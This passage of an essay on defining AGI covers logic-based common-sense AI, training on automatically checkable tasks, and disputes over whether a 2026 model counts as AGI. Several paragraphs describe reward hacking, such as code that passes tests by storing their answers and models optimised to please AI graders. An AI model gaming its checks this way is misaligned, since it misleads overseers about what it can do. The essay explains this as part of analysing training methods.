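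One proposed repair was to prefer stories in which changes happen as late as possible. Birnbaum replies that, under this rule, if we learned that Fred survived, we would have to conclude that the gun became unloaded in the split second before the shot. But if everyone had left the room for 20 minutes, most people would suspect that something had happened to the gun while they were out. He thinks people expect Fred to die because they prefer explanations with known causes.

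Logicians found good solutions to the original problem. In 1991 Raymond Reiter showed how to write one rule for each changeable fact, covering everything that could affect it. For example, a mug is on the shelf after an action if the action put it there, or if it was there already and the action didn't remove it. The kitchen would then need about 200 rules instead of 10,000 sentences.

However, Reiter's method works only if someone can list everything that might change a fact. Such lists are hard to finish, as Nilsson shows with an example from McCarthy. A car will start if there is fuel in the tank and you turn the key, unless the tank is full of water, or there is a potato in the exhaust pipe, and so on. Nilsson describes several logics that let a program assume nothing is abnormal until it has evidence otherwise. But a program that detects the potato must still infer that it could stop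 the car from starting.

Deciding what matters is a wider problem that people often also call the frame problem. When McCarthy presented his 1958 paper, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with millions of facts in its memory would pick out the ones it needed. McCarthy proposed filing facts under the goals they help with, such as getting somewhere. That could work for a trip to the airport, but tidying the kitchen may require facts about twigs, which nobody is likely to have filed under that goal.

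### Conclusions that don't strictly follow

If the cake tin is empty and your flatmate has crumbs on her jumper, she probably ate the cake. This inference isn't a deduction, because she might only have cleared up after someone else. In "A Critique of Pure Reason" (1987), McDermott, who had worked on the logical approach, rejected the view that most reasoning is deductive and concluded that logic couldn't serve as a general theory of thinking.

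Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed and added that a reasoner has to choose which deductions are worth making. From "The mug is blue", a program can correctly deduce "The mug is blue or the moon is square", and it can keep making deductions like this forever. Which conclusions are useful depends on the program's goals, so Doyle thinks that two agents with the same beliefs could be "either intelligent or stupid", depending on their motivations.

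Nilsson replies that a guess can sometimes become a deduction if the program knows a little more. If it knows that all emeralds are the same colour, it needs to see only one green emerald to deduce that they are all green. This is correct, but someone first had to conclude that all emeralds are the same colour, and they could prove that only by examining every emerald.

McCarthy responded to McDermott in the unpublished *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He accepted that working out why a cup is empty takes more than deduction, but thought deduction was still essential. He called logic "the only game in town" and bet that anyone who invented another way to express common sense would end up "reintroducing most of logic".

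Nilsson would probably lose that bet today. Language models answer everyday questions without a store of logical sentences. They learned mostly from ordinary text, although he had considered English too ambiguous for computers to use this way. They can make deductions, as people can, but nobody had to build the rest of their knowledge around deduction.

### Skill that people can't put into words

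Most people can tie their shoelaces but would struggle to write instructions that somebody else could follow. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought much of human intelligence was like this. His book *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), an expanded version of his 1972 book, argues that people's everyday understanding rests on know-how that isn't stored as facts and rules.

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart thought rules were mainly for beginners. A learner driver might change gear at a particular speed because an instructor told her to, while an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the slope of the road without consulting a rule. If you ask her how she does it, she may just repeat what her instructor said. Asking experts for their rules is therefore a poor way to capture their skill.

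Dreyfus also criticised the use of toy worlds, such as a table of blocks. Researchers hoped to master small artificial worlds and then enlarge them or join them together until they covered real life. Dreyfus argued that real life isn't made of separate pieces. Deciding what to do with a flatmate's cheese, for example, involves hygiene, property and politeness all at once, and each of these depends on still more background. Blocks have only a shape, a size, a colour and a position, so a program that handles them perfectly may have learned nothing that helps it decide about the cheese. McCarthy admitted in his notes that even toy worlds posed serious unsolved problems.

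Dreyfus was right that researchers would make little progress by writing down rules for everything. His arguments are less convincing as evidence of a limit on computers in general, because a machine can learn a skill without anyone writing down rules for it, as GPT-6.2 Astra's knot-tying suggests. By 1992 Dreyfus was more interested in neural networks, which learn from examples, though he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had needs and bodies like ours.

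### Whether knowledge is independent of its use

Hayes and Nilsson hoped to describe what a machine should know without first deciding what it would use the knowledge for. Birnbaum argues that this is impossible. He cites QA3, a program from the 1960s that Cordell Green used to solve problems by proving theorems. It could solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, only when Green wrote the facts in certain ways. A program may be able to find the answer in a reasonable time from one description but not from another that is logically equivalent.

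Contradictions are another difficulty, because in ordinary logic anything follows from a single one. Suppose one flatmate tells the program that the mug is Maria's, and another says it isn't. From the first statement, the program can deduce "The mug is Maria's or the kitchen is on fire". From the second, it can then conclude that the kitchen is on fire, which a person told the same two things wouldn't do.

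Nilsson's answer is to keep several theories that contradict each other and use each where it works, as physicists sometimes treat light as waves and sometimes as particles. Birnbaum thinks this gives up the original aim, because someone has to choose a theory according to its purpose. He thinks knowledge can be written down only with some purpose in mind, though he agrees that a system should be able to apply the same knowledge to different purposes. He also credits the logicians with showing how much depends on what a system knows.

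He also accuses logicians of defining AI by their own method. He says that, in their view, vision, attention, emotions and the control of movement may be "very nice computer science, thank you, but it isn't AI". The accusation is a bit harsh on Nilsson, who describes connecting perception, reasoning and action as an important challenge for every approach. But it is a good warning for anyone defining AGI, who may be tempted to leave out whatever their favourite method can't do.

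### Simon's defence

Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, gives the best reply to many of these criticisms. He argues that there is no sharp boundary between well-structured problems, like the block puzzle, and ill-structured ones, like tidying the kitchen. He lists six marks of a well-structured problem:

1. There is a definite test of success that a machine could apply.
2. The solver can describe the start, the goal and every state in between.
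3. It can describe every move it might consider.
4. It can describe anything it might learn about the problem.
5. If the problem involves the outside world, its description of what actions do is completely accurate.
6. All of this takes a practical amount of computing.

Even chess isn't a fully well-structured problem. A best move exists in principle, but nobody can calculate it in most positions, so players rely on estimates and have to think again when their opponents surprise them. Someone proving a theorem may also borrow an idea from another part of mathematics that the original problem didn't mention. Simon concludes that the world hardly ever presents well-structured problems, and that people create them by preparing a problem for a solver.

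Simon then describes how an architect designs a house. The client gives the size of the family and a budget, and the architect multiplies the budget by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. Working on the design reminds the architect of other questions, such as whether the house should have one floor or two. Planning the heating raises the question of the coldest weather to expect. At any moment the architect is working on a small, fairly well-structured problem, which keeps changing as the architect remembers new considerations. Simon compares this with the design of a battleship, in which about fourteen departments worked on their own parts and settled their conflicts in meetings.

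The kitchen could work in the same way. You start with the pans, notice the jar, remember that one of your flatmates grows plants, and add "ask about the jar" to your list. Simon thinks a machine could do this with methods that already existed in 1973, plus a very large memory and a way to recognise when something in it has become relevant. Stephen Reed reviewed this claim four decades later in *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*. He agrees with Simon that the same principles apply to all problems, but adds that they apply differently as problems become more ill structured.

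Simon has a good answer to the objection that nobody can specify the goal and options in advance, because his solver doesn't need them in advance. He can also accept much of what Birnbaum says about the use of knowledge, since the solver retrieves knowledge for whatever it's trying to do. He also doesn't require every step to be a deduction. The kind of robot he describes would act on an imperfect picture of the world and correct that picture when something unexpected happened.

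Simon only partly answered the problem of relevance. The hard part is recognising that a twig in a jar might be a plant, and his diagram has a box for this, labelled as a mechanism for noticing and evoking. He expected no special difficulty in building this mechanism but admitted that researchers had little experience with such large memories. He explicitly left perception out of the paper, and he didn't discuss skills like tying shoelaces, which the memory would have to contain in some form.

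### SHRDLU and Cyc

Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, the most famous program for a toy world, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1970. It controlled a robot arm above a table with blocks, pyramids and a box, all of them simulated. A person could type a request in English, for example to find a block taller than the one the arm was holding and put it in the box. SHRDLU worked out which block the person meant, moved others out of the way if necessary, and could afterwards explain why it had moved them. It could also learn a new word, such as "steeple", from a definition.

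This was a remarkable combination of language, memory and planning for its time. But SHRDLU had no camera or real arm, and nobody else moved the blocks. Simon points out that its planning component had a complete and accurate description of its world, so it never had to correct that description. It also had no grasp of what the blocks might mean to people. A user could tell SHRDLU which blocks he owned, and it would correctly answer questions about this. But Simon remarked in a later paper that it knew what was owned without understanding what owning is.

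SHRDLU never grew into a system for the everyday world. Its creator, Terry Winograd, turned against the approach and criticised it in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), written with Fernando Flores.

In 1984, Douglas Lenat started Cyc, an attempt to cover everything. His team wrote down common knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because everyone already has it, such as that people hold a full glass the right way up. In 1986 he estimated that this would take about 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. When he died in 2023, Cyc contained tens of millions of rules and other statements, and his company was still adding more.

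The team ran into several of the problems that critics had described. To deal with contradictions, they divided Cyc into thousands of "microtheories", each of which only had to be consistent with itself. For example, vampires could exist in a microtheory about fiction but not in one about biology. To speed up reasoning, the team added more than a thousand special-purpose methods for particular kinds of question. Both solutions were sensible, but they also support Birnbaum's view that knowledge has to be organised around its uses.

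Businesses and government agencies used Cyc. Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital, for example, used it to find suitable patients for their studies. But Lenat had expected Cyc to contain enough knowledge by the mid-1990s to learn mainly by reading, and it never did. It's hard to prove that another 40 years of writing knowledge in logic wouldn't have been enough, but language models learned much of the same everyday knowledge from text without anyone translating it into logic.

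In one of Davis's examples, a gardener ties a delicate plant to a stake to protect it from the wind. Davis asks what would happen if she tied the string only to the plant, or used a cobweb instead of string. He wrote in 1998 that nobody knew how to automate the reasoning needed to answer such questions, and that he didn't expect this to change soon. Any leading language model can now answer these questions.

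Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out in 2023 that Cyc, unlike the early chatbots, could show every step that led to an answer, so a person could check where a mistake had come from. They suggested combining the two kinds of system, with Cyc checking what a language model wrote.

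## What training on automatically checkable tasks leaves out

Language models learned everyday knowledge from ordinary text, which seemed to end the old preference for formal tasks. The preference returned with a later stage of training, which AI companies have relied on heavily since about 2024, in which a model practises tasks whose results a program can mark right or wrong. These checkable tasks include more than formal ones, because nobody has to specify the permitted steps. For example, a programmer can fix a bug in any way that makes the program pass its tests. But checkable tasks still don't include wedding songs or roof disputes. A model that improved only at what a program can mark might become very good at proving theorems but remain poor at dealing with people.

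### How verifiable rewards work

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and reward, and one round goes roughly like this:

1. The model gets a problem with a known answer, such as a mathematics problem whose answer is 42.
2. It writes several solutions, say eight. They differ because a language model picks its words partly at random.
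3. A program compares each final answer with 42 and gives 1 point for a match and 0 for anything else.
4. The training software adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to write solutions like the correct ones and less likely to write solutions like the others.

Suppose two of the eight solutions are correct. The average reward is then 0.25, so each correct solution is 0.75 better than average and each wrong one is 0.25 worse. In a common version of the method, these differences determine how strongly the software pushes the model towards or away from each solution. If all eight are wrong, the differences are all zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems the model can already solve some of the time.

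*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula for the whole process. Training tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of verify(y, y*) − β × D(π, π₀)

- y is the model's answer, and y* is the known correct answer.
- verify(y, y*) is the program's mark.
- π is the model in training, and π₀ is an earlier version that serves as a reference.
- D measures how far the two versions' choices of words have drifted apart, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

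When the program looks only at the final answer, a solution with two mistakes that cancel out earns full marks.

This method suits mathematics because many problems have a single answer, and code because a computer can test a program by running it. The *Guide* also lists formal logic, games, and factual questions that a database can answer. Marking takes little effort, so a model can practise on tens of thousands of problems without anyone reading its work.

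An essay has no answer key, because two good essays on the same question may have nothing in common. A program that counted spelling mistakes would miss a bad argument. The result of a negotiation depends on how other people react, sometimes much later. If the residents of an apartment block agree to share the cost of a new roof, the agreement can still fail when the bill arrives. Somebody has to do the research to find out whether a research proposal was worth pursuing, and even then a sensible proposal may have failed through bad luck.

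According to the *Guide*, verifiable rewards can go wrong only if a model finds answers that pass the check without being correct. That is true almost by definition, but it includes many kinds of failure. For example, if the tests for a sorting program use only three lists, a model can get full marks by writing a program that stores those three lists already sorted.

### What AI has achieved where programs can check the work

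On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It also covered the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

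A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. It describes four checks:

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.
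4. Several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

Programs did nearly all of this work, but people had to do the first check. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but mathematicians have to decide whether that statement is what they mean by the Riemann hypothesis.

People also still have to work out why the proof succeeds. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether it helps anyone understand prime numbers. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that he ran his own checks on all 175,187 files and found no errors. He also began a guide for human readers, with the help of three AI systems. The November 22 draft had 265 pages and still relied on thirteen statements that it didn't fully prove. Three days later, a shortened Lean proof of 76,000 lines appeared, which should make the proof easier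 to understand.

The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of many such results. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes AI as "knocking off extremely complex unsolved math problems at a remarkable clip". It is hard to say how much of this success comes from verifiable rewards, since the same models also learn from pretraining and other methods. A reliable check also helps after training, because a model can try thousands of ideas and discard the ones that fail.

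Computer science has similar results where researchers can agree on a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents try to reduce ten faults in small language models, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. Public tests existed for these faults, so the agents could try a training method, look at the scores and try another. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The improvements also appeared on a test the agents hadn't used and in models up to 4.7 times larger.

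*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments on eight open-ended problems in AI research. A separate program did the coding, so that only the choice of experiments mattered. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human expert to reach the same score. That estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from slightly less computing than the expert to about a quarter as much. Still, many people would have expected this kind of judgement to stay human for longer. But Sherburn had chosen each problem and how to score it in advance.

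### Research without an answer key

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only the 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would pick the higher-scoring proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

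With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten points either way. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how closely each one answers it.

Baig and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance at judging proposals, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

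A commenter on LessWrong's discussion of *TASTE* thought the test was unfair to both sides. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 did little reasoning and couldn't search the web. A model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose marks on any test that uses their opinions as its answer key.

Hall and Myers had 19 AI models propose studies of cause and effect in American politics, then paired each proposal with a summary of a published paper by Jim Snyder, a leading political scientist. Doctoral students and AI models compared the two without knowing which was which. These graders preferred GPT-4's study designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time, but they preferred the designs of almost every leading model released in 2026 to his. However, they still found Snyder's research questions substantially more valuable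 than the models'.

The split makes sense if research design is closer to being checkable than the choice of question is. Students can learn from a textbook why comparing states that adopted a law with states that didn't is a poor way to find out what the law does. No such textbook exists for interesting questions, and Hall and Myers report that the human graders did not consistently agree about them, which makes Snyder's lead hard to interpret.

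In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched people on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, this test rewards predicting what other researchers will do, so a proposal for a better experiment that nobody ran would count as a miss. The result therefore doesn't contradict the graders who liked the models' designs.

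### Task lengths in different fields

METR, the evaluation group, measures progress by an AI's time horizon. This is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the AI can complete half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared results from nine existing tests:

| Kind of task | Time horizon in early 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests, programming | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
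| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving a Tesla | Calculated differently | About 20 months |

Programs can also mark the website and desktop tasks, so this gap does not separate checkable tasks from uncheckable ones. In one of those tests, 75% of failures were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks, a problem with perception and control. METR warns that tests are nearly always easy to score and therefore easy to train for. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that hardly appear in any of the nine.

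The figures have since grown so much that in May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and programs can mark them. METR also reports that AI agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Code can pass every test and still be too messy for any company to want to maintain. By November, according to Hall and Myers, METR had started to evaluate "fuzzier" tasks, such as rating critiques of philosophical arguments.

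The research organisation Epoch AI has judged AI models by the standards it applies to its own staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the organisation's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results against lists of requirements. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65%. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the successors to those two, met the standard for an employee.

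These scores are high for open-ended work and far above those of models from a year or two earlier. But they are well below the same models' scores in mathematics, and one obvious explanation is that their training focused on mathematics.

### Whether practice in mathematics improves other abilities

The gap would matter less if practising mathematics made a model better at everything. People often justify teaching mathematics this way, and researchers can test the claim on language models.

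Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, first tested more than 20 published models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved much elsewhere. The kind of training seemed to matter more than the size or design of the model. To check this, they trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems in two ways. Some copies learned to imitate worked solutions by a larger model, and another learned from verifiable rewards. The table gives the average score on four tests of each kind, using the better of the imitating copies:

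| Training | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| Imitation | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| Verifiable rewards | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

Imitation more than halved the scores in the last column, while verifiable rewards raised them. Huan and colleagues think the reason is that verifiable rewards change a model less. In one example, each model wrote an email resigning from a job. The model trained with rewards made 14 choices of words or word fragments that the original model would have ranked differently. A model trained by imitation made 158, including "Hmm" and a string of "Wait"s, which are more typical of working through a math problem.

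This is good evidence that training on mathematics needn't damage other abilities, but weaker evidence that it improves them. About two-thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from a single test of planning, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, and imitation raised that score just as much. Most of the gain in the last column came from a test of questions about a passage. The score for following instructions hardly moved, from 69.2% to 70.0%.

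Some of the gains may also come from learning how to present an answer. A model fresh from pretraining often scores below its ability because it doesn't put its answer where the marking program looks. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes this effect in a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Its score on a separate set of mathematics problems rose from 13% to 55% after a first stage of imitation, largely because that stage taught it the right format. Training with rewards then raised the score to 65%.

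The field a model is trained on also matters. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) found that training on a single field had sharply different effects on other fields depending on which field was used, and it proposes choosing each batch of problems partly by how much it is likely to help elsewhere. A model's ranking can differ even between mathematics and programming. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's software index.

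A more serious limitation of Huan and colleagues' experiment is that all twelve tests have correct answers. The experiment therefore shows transfer from some checkable tasks to others, but gives little evidence about essays or negotiations. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) addresses this limitation by separately varying whether a model practises on mathematics or on open-ended requests, and whether its reward comes from a checking program or from a reward model (a second AI that has learned to score answers).

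Models improved at mathematics and code whether the reward came from a checking program or a reward model. Training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model worked nearly as well for these skills as training on mathematics with a checking program. On open-ended tasks, models trained with a checking program improved only up to a point, whatever they were trained on. Further improvement required a reward model, and the gains grew as the requests became more open-ended.

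If this holds generally, training on open-ended tasks improves a model's mathematics surprisingly well, but training on mathematics does little for its open-ended skill. However, the models in the experiment were small and gave single replies without long reasoning, and other AI models judged the open-ended answers. No comparable experiment on the largest models appears to have been published, so the plateau could be higher for them.

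### Making more tasks checkable

AI developers can reply that the range of checkable tasks keeps growing. One way to extend it is to replace a vague standard with a rubric, which is a list of specific requirements. "Write a good apology" is hard to mark, but a rubric can require that the apology name the mistake, avoid excuses and offer to put things right. A second model then marks each requirement, and the total becomes the reward. An apology that meets two of three equally weighted requirements gets 0.67.

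Developers can also train a reward model on people's choices. *Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) combines several methods: exact matching for problems with one answer, test runs for code, and reward models for answers that people can word in many ways. For search tasks, the reward model gives each response a score, and the difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer one of them:

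probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the two scores. If they are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A's score is 2 higher, it is about 88%. The reward model learns to assign scores from many pairs in which somebody has already chosen one.

Researchers have applied the same idea to scientific judgement. *Today's Overview* (2026), a digest of AI research, describes a model that learned from 700,000 pairs of papers to predict which of two would attract more citations. Its predictions then served as the reward for a second model that proposes research ideas. This partly automates the checking of research proposals, if citations are a fair guide to their value.

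The usual objection is that training improves the score but not necessarily what the score is meant to measure. For example, papers are cited partly because their topics are fashionable, so a model rewarded for predicted citations may learn to favor fashionable topics. An apology can satisfy every item of a rubric and still sound so mechanical that it makes things worse.

Heavy training makes the problem worse, even if the scoring is quite good. If a teacher picks the highest-scoring of eight essays, she will probably get one of the better ones. If she picks from a million, she is much more likely to get one that exploits a quirk in the marking. Reinforcement learning is like the second case, because it searches through a huge number of attempts and keeps moving towards whatever scores well.

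Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks this has happened to GPT-6.2 Astra. He writes that it solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but has trouble working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, though he says most of the feedback he saw was also negative, and it doesn't establish how OpenAI trained the model.

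Simulators avoid some of these difficulties because they can score a result, such as whether a robot put a dish in the rack, without relying on anyone's opinion. But a simulator can be inaccurate. Clark describes a test in which an AI has to work out the properties of a material from a few heating experiments and a simulator that may leave out some of the physics. When the simulator did leave some out, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. They could detect the error because they also had measurements to compare with the simulation. A model trained only in a simulator has no such measurements, and a trick that works because of a mistake in the physics gets the same reward as a real skill.

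These substitutes are still useful, just as studying for exams helps students learn even though grades measure learning imperfectly. The experiments in *Where and What to Reward?* suggest that an imperfect reward model teaches open-ended skills better than an exact check on something else. In practice, it is hard to tell when a model has begun to exploit the system that grades it. Someone has to compare the grades with the judgement of people who care about the result.

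### Untrained, unmeasured or unreachable

People who say that this kind of training leaves something out can mean that models don't practise a task, that nobody measures how well they do it, or that the method could never teach it. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Lack of practice is the easiest gap to establish, but it is the weakest evidence that a model can't do a task. A model can write a decent wedding toast without ever being rewarded for one, because its pretraining data included many toasts. Developers can also add practice later, with a rubric or a reward model, if they think the skill is worth the effort.

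Lack of measurement is more dangerous because it hides damage. The model that Huan and colleagues trained by imitation improved from 27.7% to 49.8% on mathematics tests, and those tests alone would have made the training look like a success. But the same training badly damaged its ability to answer simple questions about a passage. A test of general intelligence that included only checkable tasks would similarly miss damage to tact or political judgement. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) points out that even if AI takes over every research task with a numerical score, people still have to decide which scores are worth raising.

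The claim that models cannot learn some tasks is the hardest to support. It is plausible for tasks whose results take years to appear and for tasks at which a model never succeeds, since it learns nothing when all eight of its attempts fail. But developers can often start with easier versions of a task, and they can also use other training methods. People learn to negotiate without an answer key, by watching others, taking advice and experiencing the consequences of their choices, and these experiments don't show that a machine couldn't do the same.

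Hall and Myers raise the possibility that people value a research question partly because of who thought of it, as they might value a wedding song because an old friend wrote it. If so, Snyder's lead is weak evidence about what the models can do.

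## How the choice of tasks changes forecasts and verdicts

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, set records in mathematics but failed about four-fifths of its attempts at XDOF's robot tasks. A model this uneven can be an AGI under one definition and not under another, even if everyone accepts the same test results, and this is roughly what happened when it was released.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

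Greg Brockman hedged his claim, telling reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he was using OpenAI's phrase "systems generally smarter than humans", and that the company's launch posts listed test scores without mentioning AGI. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" OpenAI's phrase is even looser than the Charter's definition, which at least limits the tasks to valuable work.

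Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts Huang's post as the third time he has announced AGI. The post didn't define the term, but in March Huang told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it meant the ability to create a $1 billion company. Nobody has shown that Astra can do this, and the technology analyst Gil Luria called the idea "a hypothetical". Success wouldn't show much breadth, since a single popular app can be worth $1 billion. Nvidia also sells chips to OpenAI and invested $30 billion in the company in February, so Huang has a reason to make the claim whether or not it is true.

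Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes Gary Marcus, who replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The complaint is fair, but some of the denials have the same problem. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said he was very confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right, since an eight-year-old can put a shirt in a washing machine. But this counts against calling Astra an AGI only if an AGI must be able to do everything an eight-year-old can.

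Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". He had asked GPT-5.6, not Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. Ben Goertzel, who had used Astra, told Musser that it only did things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. If an AGI only has to match one well-educated adult, Goertzel's first point counts in Astra's favor.

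AGI Society was more systematic, listing tests that researchers had proposed over several decades and looking for Astra's result on each. For two of the best known, the Turing test and the Lovelace test, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting one model with another's work. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it.

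### Two scores on the same test

The main evidence for Astra's generality was its performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games that come without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, gives results for two ways of running the model. In the standard setup, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. In the other, the software also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning and compressed long conversations.

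| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Software that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

One model, Astra, scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%, depending on its settings. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard software, which also treats every company's models alike. But using that software is a bit like making someone with severe amnesia play from a notepad. The higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do with the software its developer designed for it, and the lower one to how well it can decide for itself what to remember.

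ARC Prize also tested about 500 members of the public. With the better software and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The organisers had expected people to keep an advantage on this measure, because they thought an AI would need much more trial and error.

They still declined to call Astra an AGI. They define AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can", and the games cover only a small part of that. The games have fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A person could learn all the games in a few days and still need months to learn to drive or sell insurance. The refusal seems right, and would have been right even if Astra had scored 100% both ways. Marcus (2026) made a similar point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* on the day of the release. He called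 the results impressive but expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

The research company Forrester reached the opposite verdict, partly from the same games. It defines AGI as software that can pursue goals across domains on its own by learning new skills, collaborating, and building software tools. Astra wrote its own software libraries while playing, which Forrester counts as building tools, and it learned within a session, which just about counts as learning. But the first of Forrester's four stages of AGI only requires a system to work "within a specific domain under close supervision". That is hard to reconcile with Forrester's own definition, and it is close to what other people call narrow AI.

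### Different definitions, different verdicts

Here is how Astra does under nine definitions of AGI. Agüera y Arcas and Forrester reached the first two verdicts themselves, and the others follow from the published evidence.

| Definition | Tasks required | Is GPT-6 Astra an AGI? | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Anything people can ask for in words, even if done badly | Yes, like earlier language models | None |
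| Forrester | Learning skills, collaborating, building tools | Yes, barely | Learning that lasts beyond one session |
| Chen and colleagues | Almost all cognitive tasks | Probably, since they accepted earlier models | A count of the tasks it fails |
| Morris and colleagues | Most non-physical tasks, at the level of the median skilled adult | Unclear | A list of tasks, and comparisons with skilled adults |
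| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten mental abilities, with full marks for each | Unclear | A score for Astra, especially for long-term memory |
| OpenAI's Charter | Most economically valuable work, done better than people do it | Unclear, or no if most of that work is physical | Results from a sample of all paid work |
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a person can, as efficiently | Not shown | Results on open-ended and physical skills |
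| Huang, in March | Creating a $1 billion company | Not shown | The company |
| Nilsson | The jobs people do, including roofing and dishwashing | No | None, because the robot results are bad enough |

Surprisingly, the Charter's row has no GDPval result for Astra. EconoTimes (2026) pointed out that OpenAI did not report one, though GDPval is OpenAI's own test of digital work.

More testing could settle several of the middle rows, but not the disagreement between the first row and the last, because Agüera y Arcas and Nilsson required different things.

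### The ten-task bet

Marcus's own standard is a bet he made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks and agree that success at eight would be strong evidence that AI had become general. They say that four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two need experts and four are at the limit of what the most capable people can do, which matches the order of their list:

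| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
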